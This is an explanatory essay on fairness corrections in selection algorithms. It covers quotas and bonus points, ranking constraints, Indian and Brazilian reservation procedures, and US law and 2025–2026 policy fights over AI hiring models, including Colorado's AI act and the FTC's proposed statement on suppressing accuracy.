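Suppose the employer wants to hire 54 people from B. The 54th-best applicant from B scored 64, and the 146th-best from A scored 72. The employer can use those two scores as separate cut-offs, or it can add eight points to every score in B and use a single cut-off of 72. Both methods select the same 200 people. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) proves that for every bonus there is a quota that selects the same candidates, and vice versa. Someone who accepts bonus points but considers quotas unjust therefore can't be objecting to who gets the jobs in a given year.

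The two methods give different results when scores change from year to year. If B's applicants score better next year, an eight-point bonus will bring in more than 54, while a quota of 54 will require a smaller bonus. A bonus suits an employer trying to correct a known error in the scores, because it guarantees each applicant from B a known advantage. An employer trying to integrate its workforce is better served by a quota, which guarantees a number of hires. The employer can announce a bonus before anyone applies, but it needs everyone's scores before it can set the cut-offs for a quota. Both methods require data on each applicant's group.

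Estevan, Gall and Morin (2015), in *How does affirmative action without quota work?*, studied a policy at UNICAMP, a highly ranked Brazilian university, that gave bonus points to applicants from public schools and visible minorities. The policy shifted a sizable share of places towards these applicants, but they found little evidence that it changed who applied or how hard people prepared.

### A minimum at every position in the ranking

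Recruiters who search for candidates online rarely read the whole list, so a group can be well represented overall and still go mostly unseen if its members rank low. FA*IR (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. In a search for economists, women made up 27% of the top 40 results but held only one of the top ten places.

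Their algorithm sets a minimum number of protected candidates for the first position, the first two, the first three and so on. The user chooses a target share p, and the algorithm compares the list with one produced by chance. Let F(x; k, p) be the probability of getting x or fewer protected candidates in the first k positions if each position went to a protected candidate with probability p. With a 10% significance level, a list with x protected candidates in its first k positions passes at that point if:

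F(x; k, p) > 0.1

With a target of 40%, the probability of no protected candidates in the first four positions is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so a list without any is still acceptable. For the first five positions it is about 8%, so the list must include at least one by the fifth position, and it must include two by the ninth. The economist list had a woman in first place followed by nine men, so it fails at the ninth position.

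To build a list that passes, the program takes the best remaining candidate for each position. If that would leave too few protected candidates on the list so far, it takes the best remaining protected candidate instead. Because the test checks every position, even a list drawn fairly by chance would fail somewhere more than 10% of the time, so Zehlike and colleagues adjust the test to correct for this.

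A list with a 40% target can pass with two protected candidates in the top ten, so the guarantee is weaker than the target suggests. A definition in *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) makes no allowance for chance, so a 40% minimum means four in ten. It can also set a maximum for each group. The same paper proposes a method that randomizes the ranking without using the protected attribute, although shuffling alone can't guarantee any particular share. Zehlike and colleagues' method needs each candidate's group, a score and a target. They expect the user to already know that the original ranking rests on inappropriate grounds, because the algorithm can't determine this.

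### One percentage, two results

Suppose the employer reserves 54 of its 200 jobs for group B, which is 27%, the share India sets aside for "other backward classes". It is unclear whether members of B who would have been hired anyway count toward the 54.

If they don't, the reservation is "over and above" open competition:

1. The employer fills the 146 open jobs in order of score, with 126 people from A and 20 from B.
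2. It gives the 54 reserved jobs to the best remaining applicants from B.
3. The result is 126 from A and 74 from B.

If they do, the 54 jobs are a guaranteed minimum:

1. The employer lists the 200 best scorers, 170 from A and 30 from B.
2. B is 24 short of its minimum, so the next 24 people from B replace the 24 lowest-scoring people from A.
3. The result is 146 from A and 54 from B.

The results differ by the 20 jobs that members of B won in open competition. A programmer could accidentally switch between the results by changing the order of two steps. If the program fills the reserved jobs first, they go to B's top scorers, including the 20 who would otherwise have won open jobs, and the result is 146 and 54. If it fills the open jobs first, the result is 126 and 74.

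The choice also affects the four-fifths test, the US rule of thumb that compares the groups' selection rates. The last row of this table applies Zehlike and colleagues' test with a target of 27%, without their adjustment for repeated testing.

| What "27% for B" means | Jobs (A/B) | Selection rates (A/B) | Ratio | Four-fifths test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 jobs over and above open competition | 126/74 | 21% / 18.5% | 0.88 | Passes |
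| At least 54 jobs | 146/54 | 24.3% / 13.5% | 0.55 | Fails |
| A ranking that chance could produce at 27% | 154/46 | 25.7% / 11.5% | 0.45 | Fails |

The employer would have to set a guaranteed minimum of 37% to get 74 hires from B. If B's scores improved so that 60 of its members were among the 200 best scorers, a minimum of 54 would no longer affect who is hired, but an over-and-above reservation would still add jobs for B.

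### How India's algorithm favoured the wrong candidate

Indian law combines two kinds of reservation. As Sönmez and Yenmez (2021) explain in *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?*, "vertical" reservations, for listed castes and tribes and other backward classes, are in addition to any open posts that members of these groups win on merit. "Horizontal" reservations, for groups such as women and people with disabilities, guarantee a minimum number of posts within each vertical category and within the open posts.

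Officials have confused horizontal reservations with vertical ones. The public service commission in Rajasthan had 59 open posts, with 11 reserved for women. The 59 best candidates included 11 women, so filling every post in order of merit would have met the minimum. Instead, the commission filled 48 posts in order of merit, which brought in all 11 of those women, and then gave the other 11 posts to women, for a total of 22. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had wrongly treated a horizontal reservation as a vertical one.

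A more serious flaw came from a procedure that the Supreme Court set out in 1995. When there were too few women in the open posts, officials filled the gap only with women from the general category, meaning people with no vertical reservation. Sönmez and Yenmez show what can go wrong with five candidates, here in order of score:

1. a general-category man
2. another general-category man
3. a Scheduled Caste man
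4. a Scheduled Caste woman
5. a general-category woman

Two of the three posts are open, and one of those must go to a woman. The third is reserved for the Scheduled Castes. Under the 1995 procedure, the first man gets an open post, the general-category woman gets the open post for women, and the Scheduled Caste man gets the reserved post. The Scheduled Caste woman gets nothing, although she outscored the woman who was hired and would have got a post if she had not declared her caste.

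Hiding a candidate's caste might not have helped, since officials can often infer it from a surname or a diploma. Sönmez and Yenmez found evidence that officials in parts of India used such information to exclude candidates from the open posts for women. In June 2021, a search for "horizontal reservation" in an Indian legal database returned 2,067 cases in the Supreme Court and the state high courts.

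The Supreme Court corrected the flaw in December 2020. *Saurav Yadav v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (Lalit, 2020) concerned a recruitment drive for 41,610 police constables. Sonam Tomar, a woman from the other backward classes, was rejected with 276.59 marks, while the last general-category woman selected had 274.89. The state was following orders from its own high court. In 2016 the state's lawyers had argued that women of every caste should be allowed to compete for the open posts, and a high court judge had called the argument "malicious".

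Lalit agreed with the state's lawyers. The high court's reading would in effect have reserved the open posts for people outside the listed groups. A reservation may let someone with a lower score be chosen over a general-category candidate, he wrote, but "the converse can never be true". The court ordered the state to offer jobs to all women from the other backward classes who had scored more than 274.89, and let the general-category women keep theirs.

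The algorithm needs only a small repair. When officials fill the open posts, including those for women, they consider everyone. They then fill each reserved category from its remaining members. In the five-person example, the Scheduled Caste woman takes the open post for women, and the general-category woman is not hired.

The court endorsed this procedure without requiring it. But Sönmez and Yenmez proved that it is the only one that meets four conditions the court did impose:

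- Nobody loses to a lower scorer in a category for which both are eligible, unless this is necessary to meet a horizontal minimum.
- Anyone entitled to an open post, including one set aside for women, gets an open post and does not use up a reserved one.
- Officials meet every horizontal minimum as far as there are eligible candidates.
- No post stays empty while someone eligible for it is available.

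The proof assumes that each person counts towards at most one horizontal reservation. Indian law doesn't specify whether a woman with a disability who is hired counts towards the minimum for women, the minimum for people with disabilities, or both. If there is one post for each group and she counts towards both, the other post is open to a man without a disability. If she counts only once, the other post must go to another woman or another person with a disability. Sönmez and Yenmez prefer to count her once, partly because counting her twice makes the best selection hard to compute. *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2026) counts her towards both, and notes that counting each person once may produce more affirmative action but somewhat lower the merit of those selected.

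### Brazil's incentive to claim less

Brazil's federal universities had a similar problem for a different reason. To carry out the quota law of 2012, the education ministry divided the places in each degree programme into five sets, four of them for pupils from public schools. In a state where minorities make up 25% of the population, a programme with 80 places would have had:

| Applicants with first claim on the set | Places |
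|---|---|
| Public school, low income and minority | 5 |
| Public school and low income | 15 |
| Public school and minority | 5 |
| Public school only | 15 |
| Everyone else | 40 |

Applicants competed on exam grades for the set of seats that matched the characteristics they had claimed. This guaranteed the mix of students the law required, provided enough people applied for each set. However, *College Admission with Multidimensional Privileges* (Aygün and Bó, 2020) found that a poor Black applicant could be rejected while a poor white applicant with a lower grade was admitted, because more strong candidates had applied for her set. She could sometimes get in by not mentioning her race.

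Their example has eight places, four open and one in each of the other sets. Two applicants qualify under all three headings and compete for one place, so the one with the lower grade is rejected. Three applicants with even lower grades are admitted because each is the only applicant in their set. If the rejected applicant had claimed only public schooling and low income, she would have taken one of those three places.

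Aygün and Bó looked for signs of this in the cut-off grades of 3,187 programmes in 2013. In 1,730 of them (54%), at least one set of places had a higher cut-off than a set for people claiming fewer disadvantages. (The paper's abstract gives 49%.) For economics at the university UNIFESP, applicants who claimed public schooling and low income needed 732.68, while 719.26 was enough for an open place. The economists had no grades for rejected applicants, so they can't prove that anyone lost a place this way. But with nearly 14 candidates for every place across the system, it probably happened often.

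They think the ministry had assumed that people with more disadvantages would always have lower grades, so nobody would gain by hiding a disadvantage. They propose letting applicants compete for every set of places whose conditions they meet. In the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, a low-income minority student would be considered for the places for minorities, those for low-income students and those for people who are both. Claiming another disadvantage could then never hurt an applicant.

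Under this solution, strong applicants with several disadvantages can take places meant for people with only one, so a university can no longer guarantee the exact mix of students. Aygün and Bó prove that when some applicants with more disadvantages outscore others with fewer, no procedure can always deliver both the exact mix and fairness between individuals. They would give up the exact mix, because they think the law was meant to help disadvantaged people, not to fix the number with each combination of disadvantages. I think they are right about the purpose, although a group that seldom wins places in open competition might reasonably prefer a guaranteed mix.

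Brazil's system also depends on applicants' declarations. Zeidan and colleagues report that candidates must state whether they are competing for general or reserved places, and that committees verify their claims. The policy still achieved its main aim. *Affirmative Action in Centralized College Admission Systems* found that it raised the representation of public-school students of colour in the most selective federal degrees by 73%.

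### What a preference costs in merit

If scores measure merit accurately, each job moved to a lower scorer reduces the total merit of the people hired. The over-and-above reservation moves 44 jobs from A to B, and the guaranteed minimum moves 24. The average loss per job also rises with the number moved, because the employer has to go further down B's list and reject better and better candidates from A. Indian procedures limit the loss by selecting by merit within each category, a principle that *The Over-and-Above Implementation of Reserve Policy in India* (2023) describes as essential to the country's balance between affirmative action and excellence.

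How large the cost is depends on how steeply performance falls with scores near the cut-off. Mathioudakis and colleagues estimated this for a sought-after engineering degree in Chile. They had the test scores of about 3,500 people who applied in 2017, and the first-year grades of about 3,000 students admitted between 2010 and 2014. They looked for the policy that maximized:

average predicted performance − λ × |gap in admission rates|

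Here λ is how much predicted performance the university will give up to narrow the gap. With λ set at 100, it would give up one unit for each percentage point by which the gap narrows.

The best bonuses were 30 points for low-income applicants, 35 for those from public schools and 9.4 for women. The top applicant scored about 833 and the last one admitted between 722 and 733. The bonuses for income and schooling nearly eliminated the gaps in admission rates with little loss of predicted performance. When the researchers considered all three characteristics together, the bonuses fell to 16, 26 and 7, probably because many applicants qualified for more than one.

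Mathioudakis and colleagues also tried a method that uses no information about groups. The admission score was a weighted average of school grades and test results, and they changed the weights to favour the subjects in which disadvantaged applicants did better. For income and type of school, this gave a worse trade-off than bonus points. They also found that the university's own weights predicted performance poorly. The university gave mathematics 45% and school grades 30%, while the weights that best predicted first-year results were about 24% and 48%. An institution worried that a preference would admit weaker students may already be admitting them because its score is badly designed.

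The Chilean estimate has two weaknesses. The university had never admitted people far below the old cut-off, so the researchers had to extrapolate from those it had admitted. They also assumed that applicants with the same test results would do equally well whatever their background. If students from public schools do better than their scores predict, any loss in performance is smaller than estimated, and a modest bonus might even raise performance.

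### When a reserved place raises quality

A preference can improve a selection if the people doing the scoring undervalue one group. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studied the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League introduced in 2002. The rule required teams looking for a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. Several large technology companies have since adopted versions of it.

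In their model, a committee chooses finalists for interview from group A and a smaller group B. Let α be the number of applicants from B for each applicant from A. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that true quality has the same distribution in both groups, and that a few people are far better than the rest, as with sales or citations. The share of people whose quality is at least t is:

P(quality ≥ t) = t^−(1+δ)

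The best candidates stand out more when δ is smaller. The committee judges group A correctly but divides the quality of everyone in group B by a number β, which measures its bias.

The simplest case is a committee so biased that it ranks everyone in A above everyone in B. Without the rule, its two finalists are the best and second-best people from A. With the rule, they are the best from A and the best from B. If the best person from A has expected quality z, then for large groups:

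- the second-best from A has expected quality z × δ/(1+δ)
- the best from B has expected quality z × α^(1/(1+δ))

The reserved place raises expected quality when the best applicant from B has a higher expected quality than the runner-up from A. With δ = 1, the runner-up from A has an expected quality of 0.5z. If 600 people apply from A and 400 from B, α is two-thirds and the best applicant from B has an expected quality of about 0.82z, so the rule raises the finalists' total from 1.5z to about 1.82z. If only 60 people apply from B, the expected quality of the best of them is about 0.32z, and the total falls to about 1.32z. With 150 applicants from B, the rule leaves the total unchanged.

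The case for the rule is weaker with real committees, which are less biased than this. If a mildly biased committee picks two finalists from A, the best person from B probably was weaker, and the rule forces the committee to interview her anyway. Kleinberg and Raghavan derive an exact threshold for β. With 600 and 400 applicants and δ = 1, the threshold is about 2.3, so the rule raises expected quality only if the bias is very large, with the committee seeing less than about 44% of the true quality of B's applicants. The rule does better when there are more finalists, because the person who loses a place is then further down the list. It also does better where quality has an upper limit. With such a limit, two finalists and equally large groups, even a small bias is enough for the rule to raise expected quality, provided there are enough applicants.

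The most important assumption is that both groups are equally good. This is the "we're all equal" view of Friedler and colleagues, and it doesn't hold in the running example unless the test has missed qualified people from B. An employer therefore can't cite Kleinberg and Raghavan's result to show that its scores are biased, because the result starts from that premise. The model also concerns interviews, where a mistake wastes an afternoon of the committee's time, so it is riskier to reserve a job on the same reasoning.

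Later papers extend the model. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) considers people who belong to more than one undervalued group, and finds that it helps to set minimums for combinations of groups, such as minority women, as well as for each group separately. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) studies a panel that makes many selections and sees how good the candidates from B turn out to be, on the premise that this evidence can reduce the panel's bias. A less biased panel would choose people from B more often without the rule, and when the rule did change the panel's choice, it would be more likely to replace a stronger finalist with a weaker one.

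## When does correcting an algorithm's unequal outcomes count as discrimination?

A US employer that adds eight points to the score of every applicant from group B breaks federal law if the groups are races or sexes. If it doesn't adjust the scores and hires 170 people from A and 30 from B, rejected applicants from B can sue it for disparate impact. The two rules are in tension because an employer can hardly detect an unequal outcome, let alone reduce it, without looking at which group each applicant belongs to. Whether looking at group membership counts as direct discrimination depends largely on when the employer does it and what it does next.

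### Firefighters and adjusted scores

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for promotion in its fire department. On the exam for lieutenants, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The city had to fill eight posts from the ten top scorers, all of whom were white. Officials feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, then sued the city.

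The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The majority held that the city had discarded the results because of race, which is disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The pass rates failed the four-fifths test by a wide margin, but that was not enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally good alternative, and it had neither.

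An employer that saw the 170/30 result and scrapped its ranking for that reason would be in New Haven's position. But the majority also said that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to make the test fair to people of every race. Dropping a useless question can therefore be lawful before the test but unlawful once candidates have studied for it and received their marks. This distinction is hard to apply to algorithms, because developers retrain models all the time and applicants rarely know what the current version rewards.

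In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which referred jobseekers to employers, reported aptitude scores as percentiles within each person's racial group. Critics called this "race-norming", and it is essentially the within-group ranking that Grazzi and colleagues later proposed for algorithms. A National Research Council committee recommended in 1989 that the service keep adjusting scores, because an imperfect test turned away capable Black workers more often than equally capable white ones. In 1991 Congress instead amended Title VII to forbid employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban has no exception for adjustments that make a test more accurate.

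Judges have sometimes allowed different standards for men and women. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14. Jay Bauer did 29, lost his chance to become an agent and sued. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that an employer may set different fitness standards for men and women if they reflect physiological differences and are equally demanding for both sexes. Few judges would accept the same argument for standards that differ by race.

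Applied to a hiring model, these rules give roughly the following picture when the groups are races:

| What the employer does | When it uses group membership | Position under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Compares hiring rates by group | After decisions, as a check | Lawful |
| Replaces a bad label, or picks the less unequal of two equally accurate models | In design | Probably lawful |
| Trains the model to satisfy equal opportunity | In training | Disputed |
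| Discards a finished ranking because of its racial results | After scoring | Lawful only with strong evidence of liability |
| Adds points or sets separate cut-offs | For each applicant | Forbidden for test scores |

### Can a correction be lawful?

Jason Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, defended corrections made in training. He concluded that an employer's voluntary correction should survive both *Ricci* and the ban on adjusted scores, and that some corrections by public bodies should survive strict scrutiny. One argument for this view is that a model trained under a fairness constraint has no earlier score to adjust. This argument is fairly good if the finished model ignores race, since two applicants with identical files then get identical scores. It is much weaker if the model takes race as an input, because the result may be indistinguishable from adding points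 for race. The 2023 Harvard admissions ruling has since made Bent's constitutional argument harder to sustain.

Employers may be able to avoid the problem by choosing among models. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Emily Black and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can often find several models that predict about equally well but select different shares of each group, and argues that companies should have to search for those with less unequal results. Choosing such a model before anyone applies resembles the test design that *Ricci* permits, although a court might object if the developer chose it only because of its racial results.

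Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang (2020) were more pessimistic about the usual defence of racial preferences. In *Affirmative Algorithms* they argued that most fairness methods were incompatible with the university admissions cases, which ruled out fixed weights for race. They found a better basis in cases about government contracts. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that reserved 30% of the value of city contracts for minority-owned firms, because the city had not shown that it was remedying identified discrimination. But the Court accepted that a city with such evidence could act on it. Governments have since commissioned studies that compare what minority-owned firms win with their share of the qualified firms:

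disparity ratio = share of contracts won / share of qualified firms

In the running example, B receives 15% of the jobs and makes up 25% of the qualified applicants, a ratio of 0.6. Raising the ratio to 1 would mean giving B 50 jobs, as equal opportunity requires. Ho and Xiang add that the correction must match the institution's own responsibility, as under strict compensation. This approach gives engineers a number to work with, but somebody has to prove causation, which Anderson thought hardly any university could do. The approach also comes from constitutional cases, so a private employer would still have to satisfy Title VII.

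In Europe, the debate is over whether correcting a model counts as positive action. If it does, the Court of Justice's strict limits apply, and an employer could do little more than break ties between equally qualified candidates. Hilde Weerts and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that many corrections are instead ways to comply with the ordinary duty not to discriminate. On their account, people who call every correction preferential treatment wrongly assume that the system was neutral to begin with.

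Suppose the employer's test underrates everyone in B by eight points. Adding eight points gives B's applicants no advantage over equally able people from A, and leaving the scores alone would disadvantage them. Adding 12 points would favour them. The argument therefore depends on evidence about the size of the error, and it does not cover an employer that trusts its scores but wants more people from B. An employer that treats individuals differently by sex or ethnicity also takes a legal risk, because EU law allows very few justifications for direct discrimination and a court might not agree that the employer was only removing a disadvantage. Weerts and colleagues would go further and replace the duty to refrain from discrimination with a positive duty to prevent it.

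### From disparate impact to "woke AI"

The US government has moved in the other direction. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an order that directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows and to give its enforcement low priority. The order's reasoning is that employers who fear liability for unequal outcomes will balance their hiring by race, and that this is incompatible with selection on merit.

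A president cannot repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. Regulations are easier to remove. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and Justice Department rules had long extended this to practices with discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue over such effects, so the rules depended on federal enforcement. In December 2025 the department deleted them with immediate effect and without first seeking public comment. A police force that uses federal money to run a risk-scoring tool is therefore no longer accountable to the department under Title VI for unintended racial gaps.

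Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as the main threat to both, and gives the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs as an example. Developers may build in ideological judgements only if the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House's budget office issued purchasing guidance that requires vendors to supply documents such as acceptable-use policies and summaries of how a model works. Neither the order nor the guidance regulates a private employer's hiring model.

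On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to explain when those laws conflict with federal law on deception. The order singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" on the grounds that it might force models to produce false results.

### Colorado's law and xAI's lawsuit

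Colorado had passed the law, Senate Bill 24-205, in 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing and similar matters. Companies that developed or used them would have had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. The definition did not cover companies testing their own systems for discrimination, or using a system to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Legislators later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

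Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act on 9 April 2026. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026), xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment, and that the law would make it alter training data and instructions to suit the state's views. The company also claimed that the law was too vague, burdened trade between states and violated equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

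The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on 24 April with an equal-protection claim. It argued first that the duty itself makes the state compel discrimination, since a company liable for racial gaps it did not intend will protect itself by changing its product because of race. Second, it objected that the state excused discrimination meant to increase diversity while forbidding other kinds.

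The first objection assumes that companies can reduce a gap only by treating people differently. Duke Power could have complied with *Griggs* by dropping a diploma requirement that had little to do with the work, which would have helped white applicants without diplomas too. Colorado's definition also covered only "unlawful" impact, so a company that could legally justify a gap arguably did not have to remove it. But some gaps do not come from a useless requirement, and a company worried about lawsuits might well prefer to balance its results. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims but warned that careless use of them could lead to quotas. It has never decided whether the doctrine is compatible with equal protection, a question Justice Scalia raised in *Ricci*. If courts fully accepted the Justice Department's argument, it would threaten Title VII's own ban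 on disparate impact as well as state laws.

The second objection was stronger in principle, since the exemption permitted some uses of race for only one purpose. However, the exemption was narrower than the department's press release implied. The employer in the running example could have used software to find more applicants from B, but the text did not clearly allow it to add points to those applicants' scores.

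Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on it. The governor signed the new version on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* contains neither the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination nor the exemption for diversity. From 1 January 2027, an employer whose hiring software materially influences a decision must:

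- tell applicants that it uses such software
- explain the software's role to a rejected applicant within 30 days
- let her correct factual errors in her data
- offer a review by a trained person who can overturn the decision, where this is commercially reasonable

Applicants cannot demand that the employer correct a score or a prediction. The new law therefore lets a rejected applicant from B challenge the decision in her own case, but it doesn't require anyone to examine why B received only 30 of the 200 jobs. If she sues for discrimination, she has to rely on existing anti-discrimination law. The new law confirms that both developers and employers can be liable under that existing law, divides the fault between them, and stops either from using a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto the other.

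California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but give companies a different incentive. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. There is an exception for tools that only assess applicants' ability to perform, provided they work and do not unlawfully discriminate. A company that wants to rely on this exception has good reason to compare results by group.

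xAI's lawsuit is still alive. Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, a magistrate judge's ruling of 27 April, approved an agreement between the parties to pause it. xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, and may amend its complaint. Colorado's attorney general may not act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also covers the replacement law, which only the attorney general can enforce. If Colorado adopts the rules on 31 December 2026, xAI will have until 28 January to file, so companies could break the new law for at least its first few weeks without facing a penalty under it.

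The attorney general published draft rules in August 2026 and revised them on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general had promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations", but that this promise was not binding. The Chamber wanted 12 months to comply. By early December, the attorney general had not issued final rules and the court had not ruled on an injunction. The repeal removed the main targets of the equal-protection claim, but xAI might still object on free-speech grounds to the documents developers must give customers.

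### Can a fairness correction deceive users?

On 1 July 2026 the FTC published the proposal that the December order had requested, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC reasons that users reasonably expect AI systems to aim at accuracy because companies advertise them as accurate and objective. On this reasoning, a company that secretly steers outputs towards some other goal deceives its users, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot's invented facts, do not generally count as deception. A company can protect itself by disclosing its aims prominently rather than in fine print. The FTC also suggested that federal law may override state laws that require such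 steering.

The FTC cited Colorado's revised law as an example, particularly its liability section, which mostly confirms that ordinary discrimination law applies to AI developers. The FTC's reasoning therefore seems to apply to any company that changes a model to avoid breaking civil rights law, whether or not its state has an AI law.

The privacy group EPIC asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law and not to discriminate against them when they apply for a job or a loan. It cites a civil rights coalition's poll in which 75% of people wanted companies to prove that AI used for such decisions does not discriminate. The poll does not show whether they would approve of adjusting scores by group. EPIC also says that biased systems are themselves unfair under Section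 5, because they cause serious harm that applicants cannot avoid and that no benefit outweighs. It points to the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system particularly harmed women and Black, Asian and Latino customers. The present commission is unlikely to extend that approach, since it retreated from disparate impact in August 2026.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) agrees with the FTC that a patchwork of state laws is harmful, but thinks the proposal needs substantial revision. It argues that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, so the government cannot punish a company merely for answers the government considers ideologically biased. It also argues that deception requires a misleading claim about something that matters to customers, and that the major AI companies tell users outputs may be wrong. ICLE rejects the part of the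 proposal about overriding state laws, saying it knows of none that makes it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. EPIC, which has quite different views of regulation, rejects that part too, saying the FTC cannot override state law with a policy statement.

ICLE's free-speech argument applies better to chatbots than to hiring models. An employer that uses a score to reject someone is making a hiring decision, which the law has long regulated. The FTC's theory is also hard to apply to hiring, because the user is normally the employer. If the employer asked for a model that satisfies equal opportunity, the vendor does not deceive the employer by supplying one. A vendor that clearly described the correction in its sales material would probably be safe under the FTC's proposed statement, though its customer might still be liable under Title VII. As of early December, the Federal Register had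 listed no final version of the statement.

### Is the uncorrected output the accurate one?

The December order and the FTC's proposal treat a model's output as accurate until someone interferes with it. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique, argues that this misunderstands how developers build AI systems. A model has no natural output that exists before its developers make choices. For a hiring model, they choose the label, the data and how to count errors, and each choice can change who gets the jobs.

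What counts as accurate depends on the label an algorithm is trained to predict. An American health-risk tool used costs as a proxy for illness. Replacing that label reduced the racial gap and made the tool more accurate for the purpose hospitals intended.

Counting errors also involves a choice about how much weight to give each group's errors. Suppose one model misjudges 5% of A's 600 applicants and 20% of B's 400, which is 30 + 80 = 110 errors. Another misjudges 8% of A and 16% of B, which is 48 + 64 = 112 errors. A standard training program picks the first model because it makes two fewer errors in total. An employer that prefers the second judges 16 more of B's applicants correctly and 18 fewer of A's. It would be odd to call that suppressing accuracy, since it adds only two errors among 1,000 applicants.

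Sometimes a model must use group membership to be accurate. Suppose 60% of applicants from group A who score 65 are qualified, and 70% of applicants from group B who score 60 are. A ranking that ignores groups puts the applicant from A first, although the applicant from B is more likely to be qualified. Adjusting the scores by group improves the prediction, but if the groups are races and the score comes from an employment test, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids the employer to do so. A lawmaker can still defend this ban by arguing that race should not count in a person's score, but not by arguing that unadjusted scores are always more accurate.

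The FTC's premise is sound in other cases. If the scores in the running example predict sales equally well for both groups, moving from 170/30 to 150/50 gives 20 jobs to people who will probably sell less. A vendor that promised a list of the 200 best salespeople and delivered the 150/50 list without saying so would have misled its customer. But it could have done this without falsifying any predictions, by reporting every score correctly and applying a different rule for choosing among the applicants.

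## What goes wrong when a fairness test made for one country is used in another?

A fairness test such as the American four-fifths rule needs a list of groups to compare, a way to tell who belongs to each, and someone who will act on a bad result. An employer in Chicago usually has all three, but one running the same software in Bengaluru or Lyon may not, and the test may then produce a reassuring number that means very little.

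The best-known account of the problem concerns India. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 people who had spent 10 to 30 years working with marginalized communities or on social justice. Eleven were computer scientists, nine were activists and six worked in law and public policy. The researchers, who worked at Google, also studied news reports, policy documents and AI systems introduced in India since 2009. They reached three conclusions:

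- Indian data, and the models trained on them, often misrepresent people.
- The makers of AI systems are socially distant from the people affected, and apply lower standards to products for Indians.
- Officials, lawmakers and journalists have too much faith in AI to question it.

Interviews like these can show how a test fails, but not how often. The researchers found some interviewees through personal contacts and looked for people who already worked on injustice, so critics of technology were probably over-represented. The paper also predates the spread of chatbots and is now mostly a record of India around 2020.

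### Which groups to compare

Early research on algorithmic fairness mostly examined race and sex, as Americans understand them. An employer in India that checked only these would miss discrimination by caste, religion and tribe. Sambasivan and colleagues put Dalits, people once treated as untouchable, at 17% of the population, Adivasis (indigenous peoples) at 8% and Other Backward Classes at 40%. Tejaswita Kharel, a technology policy researcher in Delhi, pointed out on a panel that caste also matters in Nepal, Bangladesh and Pakistan (Digital Watch, *WS #205 Contextualising Fairness*, 2024).

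The same word can also refer to different groups in different countries. South Africa's Employment Equity Act counts Coloured people as Black, so an auditor who used American racial categories in Cape Town would compare the wrong people. Some groups have no close American equivalent. Hijras, a marginalized transgender and intersex community in South Asia, may live together in one home, and a model built for family households may treat them as fraudulent or fail to register them.

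### Phones, surnames and postcodes

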